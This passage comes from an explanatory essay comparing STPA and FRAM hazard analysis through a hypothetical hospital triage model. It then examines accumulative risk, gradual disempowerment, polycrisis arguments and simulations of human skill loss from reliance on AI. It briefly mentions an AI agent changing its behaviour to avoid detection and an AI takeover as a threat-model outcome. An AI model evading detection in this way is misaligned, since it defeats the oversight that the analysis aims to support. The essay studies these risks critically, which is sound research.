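They also separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. Nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design have a calculated average time between failures of 10,000 years. Similarly, a more accurate triage model would not protect patients if the ambulance service used its ratings for a question they were never meant to answer.

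Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a "process model", its picture of whatever it controls. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong, as when the lander's software wrongly registered the craft as already on the ground. Control also includes indirect influences on behaviour, such as policies and shared values.

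Whether a command is safe can depend on what other controllers are doing. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, because there is usually little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, a nurse at one of the ten hospitals who closes a full department to ambulances protects the patients inside, but if all ten departments close on the same evening, new patients have nowhere to go.

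### STPA for the ten hospitals

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts define what they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could happen.

#### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hospitals, it might be a patient's death or lasting injury. A hazard has a narrower meaning here than in most risk analysis. It is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A wrong urgency rating is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts leave it out at this stage because listing causes too early makes it easy to overlook others. Two hazards are enough for the example:

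- H1: A patient waits longer than is safe for their condition.
- H2: An ambulance takes a seriously ill patient to a full department when another has room.

Analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. For H2, the constraint is that ambulances must take seriously ill patients to a department with room whenever there is one. A further constraint can limit the damage if the first is broken. For example, if such a patient reaches a full department, somebody must notice and arrange a transfer.

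#### The control structure

Next, analysts draw the controllers, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up, and write down the information each controller needs.

| Controller | Command | Feedback | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatcher | Divert ambulances from a hospital | Urgency ratings from all ten hospitals | Which departments have room |
| Triage nurse | Treat a patient now, or let them wait | The model's rating and the patient's appearance | How ill the patient is |
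| Hospital manager | Set how often nurses recheck waiting patients | Monthly figures on waiting times | Whether the rechecks catch mistakes |

In the first row, the dispatcher needs to know how much room there is, but the ratings show only how ill the patients are. Thirty people with sprained wrists can fill a department even if the model correctly rates them all as mild cases. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can make a flaw like this obvious.

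#### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Analysts then consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard. For the dispatcher's command to divert ambulances, they might write the following.

| Type | Unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The dispatcher does not divert ambulances when the department is full |
| Wrongly given | The dispatcher diverts ambulances from the only department that has room |
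| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The dispatcher diverts ambulances half an hour after the department has filled up |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The dispatcher ends the diversion while the department is still full |

Each entry has to describe the situation that makes the command unsafe, because diverting ambulances is sometimes right. That description must state the real situation, not what the controller believes. "The department is full" belongs in the table, while "the dispatcher thinks it has room" is a cause, which analysts consider in the next step. Analysts include an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

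Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that they cover every way one command can be unsafe. Analysts can still overlook a command, or a situation in which somebody might give it.

#### Scenarios

In the last step, analysts explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. Several scenarios could leave ambulances heading for a full department:

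- The model underrates patients at all ten hospitals, so the departments look emptier than they are.
- The ratings are correct, but patients with mild complaints have taken all the space.
- The nurse in charge assumes that the dispatcher can see the department is full, while the dispatcher assumes that a full department would telephone.
- The dispatcher diverts an ambulance, but its crew doesn't get the message.

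In the second and third scenarios, no equipment has failed and nobody has broken a rule. Testing the triage model more thoroughly would not have prevented either. One new requirement deals with the first three scenarios. Each hospital must count its free places and report the number to the dispatcher every ten minutes, without using the model's ratings.

Finding scenarios takes more imagination than filling in a table of four types. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

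### FRAM for the same hospitals

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM to study how everyday work varies. Analysts start with a list of activities instead of a hierarchy of controllers. They describe each activity by six aspects, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. At one of the hospitals, the activity "check the model's rating" might look like this.

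| Aspect | Meaning | Checking a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it changes | A new rating |
| Output | The result | A confirmed or corrected rating |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The nurse has seen the patient |
| Resource | What it uses up | The nurse's time |
| Control | What regulates it | A rule that nurses check every rating |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | Within ten minutes of the rating |

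Two activities are coupled if the output of one is also one of the five other aspects of the second. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) describes how analysts find these couplings by matching names. If "number of free places" is the output of counting places and an input to directing ambulances, they draw a line between the two activities. They then consider how each output normally varies, and what would happen if several activities varied at once while each stayed within its acceptable range.

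Suppose the region has adopted the requirement from STPA. At each hospital, the same nurse checks the ratings and reports the free places. Checking a rating takes three minutes, and counting the free places normally takes two. Someone watching the work would see the nurse walk round the department to count, although the written procedure may suggest that the nurse can read the number off a screen. The walk takes three minutes when patients are lying on trolleys in the corridor.

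| Patients arriving in an hour | Minutes per count | Minutes for checks | Minutes for six counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| 16 | 2 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| 14 | 3 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The nurse can cope with two more patients or with slower counts, but not with both. They are likely to happen together, because extra patients crowd the corridor. When both happen, the nurse is six minutes short and has to skip either two checks or two reports. If the nurse skips the reports, the dispatcher works from old figures and may keep sending ambulances. Three more patients in the next hour would leave the nurse 15 minutes short.

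The minutes add up, so the interaction contrast for total working time is 66 − 60 − 60 + 54 = 0. For work left undone, the contrast is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, because nothing goes undone until the total passes 60 minutes. Researchers who studied patient numbers and counting times separately would conclude in each case that the nurse has enough time.

The earlier use of STPA did not reveal this problem, and the new requirement helped to cause it. Analysts who repeated STPA after the change might have listed a late report as unsafe and guessed that the nurse was busy. But a control diagram shows commands and feedback, and nothing in it prompts analysts to notice that two tasks compete for the same nurse. In FRAM, "the nurse's time" appears as a resource for both tasks.

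FRAM could also have shown that the dispatcher lacked information, because "number of free places" would have been an input that no activity produced. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a team building a FRAM model realised that the original specification lacked several important functions. However, FRAM has no equivalent of the four types of unsafe command, so analysts could have added the missing report without considering what would happen if the dispatcher ended a diversion too soon.

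### Applications to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems. One predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands, so that doctors can order tests earlier. Another, under development in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each change. The third case covers text-to-image programs, which artists use to make storyboards for videos.

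The lead author carried out all three analyses. For the sepsis system, she relied mainly on a published paper and also met the developers. For the insulin system, she met monthly with two researchers for eight months. For the image programs, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team then drew three control diagrams per system, covering development as well as use.

The sepsis case is the clearest example of a hazard that a test of the model alone would miss. The alert could be accurate enough to pass an audit, and a baby could still come to harm because a doctor misunderstood it or trusted it too much. The alert's role also depends on hospital policy. It is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The triage model would likewise in effect control nurses if the ten hospitals forbade them to overrule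 it.

In the other two cases, Rismani and colleagues identified problems such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin and a badly chosen threshold for an image filter. They also found that image model developers often have no way to give feedback to the people who assembled the training data. The basic steps of STPA needed few changes, but the team broadened the list of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity, and added scenarios in which a developer retrains or updates a model and the existing safeguards no longer suit it.

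These case studies show that an analyst can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI, though none of the three systems was an AI agent that chooses its own tools. Nobody compared the scenarios with later incidents or had a second team analyse the same systems by another method, so the studies don't show that STPA prevents accidents.

Some evidence of practical benefit comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, though it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

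Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, FRAM and a related method for early design documents to study an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write software. Working from public information, they found that some risks come from the way people, software and procedures interact, and would not appear in tests of the model alone. They consider STPA and FRAM complementary and suggest using STPA first. Because the same team applied both, the study cannot separate differences in the results due to the methods from those due to the analysts' choices.

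The founders of the two approaches are harder to reconcile. Hollnagel contrasts his own view of safety with what he says engineers do now, which he calls Safety-I. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A hospital can use both methods without settling that argument, since it is a real problem that the dispatcher lacked information and also that the nurse lacked time.

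### What the methods cost

The results depend on the analyst, who has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who controls whom. If an analyst had drawn the boundary around one hospital, the dispatcher would not have appeared in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to derive different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to make judgements open to inspection. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists. This should catch some omissions, but it multiplies the work in a method that already takes time and training.

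STPA also misses some aspects of relationships because it treats them as commands and feedback. For example, two nurses may decide together, or one may defer to the other's experience, without either controlling the other. Rismani and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of STPA.

FRAM depends heavily on observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how work is supposed to happen, which they acknowledge limited their analysis. They also had to depart from the usual assumption that technology varies little. That assumption is more reasonable for a blood-pressure monitor than for a language model, which may rate the same patient differently if a nurse words the symptoms differently.

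A more serious limit is that FRAM treats variation as the result of people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Suppose one hospital regularly and falsely reports that it is full to have quieter evenings. An analyst using FRAM might see late or inaccurate reports and recommend more staff, which would not stop the false ones. The same weakness would matter if an AI agent changed its behaviour to avoid detection. STPA suits such cases better because analysts consider the worst conditions in which a command could be given, and Leveson and Thomas also recommend it for computer security. However, analysts using STPA must still imagine what an opponent would do.

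Neither method yields a probability. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed STPA themselves, and their handbook gives no details of these comparisons. Even if they are right, a longer list isn't always more useful, since a hospital with money for two improvements, for example, would still have to choose among fifty scenarios.

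### The case for numbers

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. The Bayesian network described earlier provides such estimates for the hospitals. At least four hospitals have wrong ratings in about 5% of weeks. In those weeks, the probability that ambulances go to full departments is 0.6, compared with 0.001 in other weeks, so this happens in about 1.6 weeks a year.

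Suppose reports of free places would reduce the 0.6 to 0.06, and better training for dispatchers would halve the 0.001. Both improvements might appear on a list of recommendations from STPA. With the reports, the weekly probability would be

0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004,

or about one bad week in five years. With the training alone, it would be

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0305,

which would prevent about one bad week in 40 years. A manager who had only the list could easily have chosen the training because it was cheaper.

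Leveson and Thomas doubt that such figures mean much. They argue that the probability of a failure can be calculated only if the failure happens at random, and that neither software nor people behave randomly. They cite aircraft batteries that the manufacturer estimated would release hot gas once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

The batteries are a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but not to avoid estimating. Software that always gives the same wrong answer for certain symptoms can still cause harm at a measurable rate, because patients with those symptoms arrive at different times. Kaplan and Garrick also treat probability as a state of knowledge, so an analyst who knows little can give a wide range. Anyone who refuses to estimate still has to decide which problem to fix first, and that decision implies a judgement about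 likelihood and severity.

A better objection is that the necessary data may not exist. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their scenarios because they thought estimates from public documents would seem more reliable than they were. They also say that there is no established way to divide the path to loss of control over AI into steps, no record of catastrophes, and no mature test of how likely a model is to behave dangerously. This is a fair reason for outsiders to stop at a list of scenarios, but it applies less to an organisation that can observe its own work. The hospitals could record for a month how often reports arrive late and how many ratings go unchecked, and use the results to decide whether they need another nurse.

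The two kinds of method are therefore less opposed than the argument between their supporters suggests. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the tools for building scenarios, before anyone estimates how likely those scenarios are. In the hospital example, the Bayesian network could show how much the reports were worth, but it had no variable for free places until somebody noticed that the dispatcher needed to know about them. It would also have left out the nurse's workload, so the estimate of one bad week in five years is too optimistic if the reports often arrive late on crowded evenings.

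## Slow harm without a triggering event

Nurses at one of the ten hospitals might slowly lose the ability to judge urgency without the model. Each month they would check slightly fewer ratings, get less practice, and trust their own judgement less. An event tree can't represent this decline because it has to begin with an event, and no single event starts the decline.

An analyst could begin the tree later, with an outage that leaves the nurses on their own. But how much harm the outage did would depend on how much skill the nurses had already lost, which the tree would represent as a fixed number. Several researchers think AI could weaken whole societies in a similar way.

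### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could pose one. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. On the accumulative hypothesis, it follows from many smaller disruptions:

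1. AI systems cause many disruptions, none of them existential by itself.
2. The disruptions interact and weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust faster than these can recover.
3. Once they are weak enough, a modest shock makes them fail together.
4. Civilisation cannot recover from that failure.

This path still ends with a triggering event, but that event explains little of the harm, since a different shock could have had the same effect a year later. The amount of resilience society had already lost matters more.

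Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. After years of manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. However, an attack on that scale is a large shock that might devastate a healthy society too, so the scenario does not show how much the earlier erosion contributed.

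The fourth premise is the weakest, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and notes how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a global disruption would be permanent.

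### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs no trigger at all. It resembles what Chin calls gradual loss of control and classes as multi-agent and non-linear. Their argument makes six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly serve human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
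3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company can use its wealth to change the law and then become wealthier still.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may struggle even to survive.

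Slow harm can occur even when every AI does what it is told. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its offices because its rivals are getting ahead.

The third claim has the least direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Such states are often less responsive to their people. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. A government's need for its citizens' taxes may matter more for creating democratic institutions than for keeping them.

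Norway is also a poor test, because even an oil state needs human soldiers, judges and officials, who can refuse an order. AI might replace them as well. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of this dependence on people is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is fair, but it also means their claim can't be tested against history.

### A polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) considers how several harms from AI could make one another worse. His argument has three premises. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone (a large positive interaction contrast). The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total damage will be enough to destroy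 humanity's long-term potential.

Bales supports INTERACTION by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people can protect themselves from many harms and so have less reason to prevent them. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. The result might be an extreme concentration of power, a world run by competing AI systems that nobody controls, or an AI takeover that a healthier society could have stopped.

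Bales acknowledges that CATASTROPHE is speculative. It is also in tension with INTERACTION, since a dictatorship needs a strong state and the harms are supposed to weaken states. Bales answers that some states may grow stronger while others weaken, or that a weak state may suffer a coup and then become strong.

INTERACTION has a less obvious weakness. Bales deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly and sets aside interactions that reduce harm, such as an alarming accident that leads to better regulation. Including them can change even the sign of the interaction. Suppose disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone 20, but the two together would do 50 because a distrustful public ignored official advice. The contrast is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. If the attacks also frightened the government into measures that prevented 25 units of harm, the total would be 25 and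 the contrast −5.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and the argument supports this claim. NASA similarly studies ways a mission could fail without assuming that failure is likely.

### Objections

Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns society's ability to correct itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Countries also differ in how well they can absorb job losses, and the EU, with its stronger protection for workers, may do better than the United States. Jedlička therefore expects many branching paths, some of them violent,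 instead of one smooth decline.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that an AI-equipped police force could stop protests before they had any effect, and that one institution's attempt to correct another can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

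Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. But neither paper specifies how strong resistance would have to be to halt the decline, and Jedlička admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička and Kasirzadeh disagree about which feedback is stronger, and historical examples alone cannot settle that.

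Another objection is that the arguments need many claims to be true at once. If each of the six claims about disempowerment had an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 60% each, it would be about 5%. This is a good reason not to assume that a persuasive story is likely, but even a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment would justify a good deal of research.

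The most damaging objection to accounts of slow harm is that almost any evidence could fit them. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence while the economy grows quickly and public services improve, so their account is compatible with both prosperity and hardship. Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful, by arguing that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for monitoring and simulation. But monitoring can test the hypothesis only if researchers say in advance which measurements would count against it. Otherwise, they can interpret every result as support.

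### Tools for slow feedback

A causal loop diagram is the simplest tool for such cases. An arrow with a plus sign joins two quantities that rise and fall together, and one with a minus sign joins two that move in opposite directions. At the hospital, more reliance on the model means less skill, and less skill means more reliance, so both arrows carry a minus sign. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change, while a loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts it. For example, more reliance may lead to more missed errors and then to more complaints, which make nurses rely on the model less.

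The diagram cannot show which loop is stronger. To find out, analysts use system dynamics, which treats a quantity such as skill as a stock that practice adds to and forgetting reduces. A computer updates every stock step by step, so it can simulate feedback loops that take years as well as those that take minutes, as in a stock-market crash.

System dynamics usually works with averages. In an agent-based simulation, each nurse has their own skill level and follows their own rules, perhaps copying whichever colleague seems to do best. This takes more work and more assumptions, but it can show whether a hospital with an average skill of 50 has nurses who are all near 50 or half experts and half beginners. Tracked indicators are measurements that people repeat over the years to check whether the real world is changing as a simulation predicts.

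### Five years with a triage model

Suppose a hospital scores its nurses and its triage model by the percentage of difficult test cases they rate correctly. The nurses score 80 and accept 20% of the model's ratings without checking them. Each month, their skill S moves a tenth of the way towards the percentage of patients they judge for themselves. Their reliance R changes by a fifth of the difference between the model's score M and their own:

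new S = S + 0.1 × (100 − R − S)

new R = R + 0.2 × (M − S), but never below 0 or above 100.

If the model scores 85, reliance rises from 20% to 21% in the first month. Skill starts to fall in the second month, and only from 80 to 79.9. The table shows how the nurses' score changes over time with better and worse models.

| Model's score | Nurses' score at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
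|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80 | 86 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 79 | 80 | 81 | 86 | 95 | 100 |
| 81 | 80 | 79 | 74 | 60 | 7 |
| 85 | 80 | 74 | 52 | 16 | 1 |

The outcome depends on whether the model starts out better or worse than the nurses. If it scores 79, they gradually stop relying on it and regain full skill, but if it scores 81, they end up almost helpless without it. An analyst who held reliance fixed at 20% would predict a score of 80 in every cell.

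The decline would also be hard to notice. After a year, the nurses' scores in the two middle rows differ by only two points, well within the margin of error of about eight points for a test of 100 cases. With the model that scores 85, the average quality of the ratings patients receive starts at 81, dips, and ends at 85. A manager who tracked only that figure would think the model had succeeded, until an outage left the department with nurses who could rate only 1% of difficult cases correctly.

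These rules are invented and crude. Real nurses do not forget everything, new staff arrive with fresh training, and complaints would probably make people more careful. The rules are still useful for comparing remedies. If the hospital required nurses to judge at least half of all patients themselves, their score would stop falling at 50. A more accurate triage model would only speed up the decline.

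### Published models of skill and reliance

Researchers have recently run several models of this kind. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that skill settles at a single level if people delegate a fixed share of their work to AI. If they instead delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, there are two stable outcomes: high skill with little delegation, and low skill with heavy delegation. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to low skill. It can also prolong the early gains, which hides the eventual loss for longer.

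*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which people copy those who perform better. Working with AI becomes less rewarding as more people do it, because their results become too similar. The benefit of AI is measured on a scale where 1 is the value of a fully skilled person's unaided work. As the benefit slowly rises, most people keep working without AI until it reaches about 0.925, and then nearly everyone switches. If the benefit later falls, they do not switch back until it is down to about 0.325. Between those values, the population can have high or low skill with the same technology, depending on what happened before, so returning the benefit to an earlier level may not restore the skills people had then.

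This lock-in is weaker when Frigerio and colleagues track individuals instead of averages, because people who never stopped working alone are still skilled. The population can then split into experts and people who depend on AI. The penalty Frigerio and colleagues apply to similar results also makes lock-in less likely, but it would hardly apply to a hospital, which wants its urgency ratings to agree.

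*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) tries to base such a model on evidence. It cites a study in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel found 21% fewer once the AI was taken away. In another, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an exam without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such fall. In the paper's simulations, human skill stays above 0.8 while AI's ability is below 0.8 of an expert's. Human skill drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more skill than they would otherwise have.

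There is little reason to trust the exact threshold. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting in each field from a single measured decline, which, as they acknowledge, guaranteed a good fit in those fields. Their larger test uses school mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022, with internet access as a proxy for delegation, so it provides very little evidence about AI. By their measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, so professional skills should by now be falling in fields that use AI heavily, which researchers could check.

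Other models give less gloomy results. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), human skill can decline, improve or rise and fall repeatedly, depending on the parameters. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) reports growth, balance and collapse from a single set of feedback loops. Such simulations show that slow decline is possible without a triggering event, but they cannot show that it is happening, because that depends on parameters nobody has measured well.

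### Indicators and the missing jobs

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking economic indicators such as the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. For culture, they propose tracking how much popular content people still create, and for politics, how complex laws have become. But we can't tell why an indicator moved just from seeing it move in the expected direction.

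A report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US illustrates the problem. It found in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap arose because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

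Nobody can count people who were never hired, so the 1.5 million is the difference between a predicted number of jobs and the measured number. The prediction depends on the assumed growth rate. In a country with 60 million white-collar workers, lowering the assumed annual rate by a quarter of a percentage point would remove about a million predicted jobs after six and a half years, which would shrink the gap by a million without any change in the actual number of jobs.

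The cause is uncertain too. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them, which would produce this pattern of missing hires. Technology companies would also produce it if they had hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. The decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers can have reorganised their work around it. The total number of missing jobs is consistent with both explanations.

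Comparing people who are more and less exposed to AI is a better test, because a general slump should affect both groups. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by college subject. For new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. However, some exposed subjects, such as computing, also depend on hiring by technology companies. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that new research on college subjects strengthens the case that AI is involved but does not rule out the correction in technology hiring as a cause.

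Even if AI were responsible for every missing job, that would not show people were losing control of society. Earlier machines eliminated many jobs, and workers in many countries gained political influence during the same period. Supporters of the disempowerment argument could make it testable by naming a result that would count against it. For example, if AI took over a large share of office work and workers' share of national income was still near 60% ten years later, the third claim would look much weaker.

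Hospitals can investigate their own slow harms more directly by running an experiment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people could still take a task back in practice, not just whether they have the right to. Five of the ten hospitals, chosen at random, could have nurses judge every patient without the model one day a week, while the other five carried on as before. All ten would test their nurses' unaided judgement every few months. If scores fell only at the hospitals without practice days, reliance on the model would be a much more likely cause than staff shortages or poor training, which should affect both groups.
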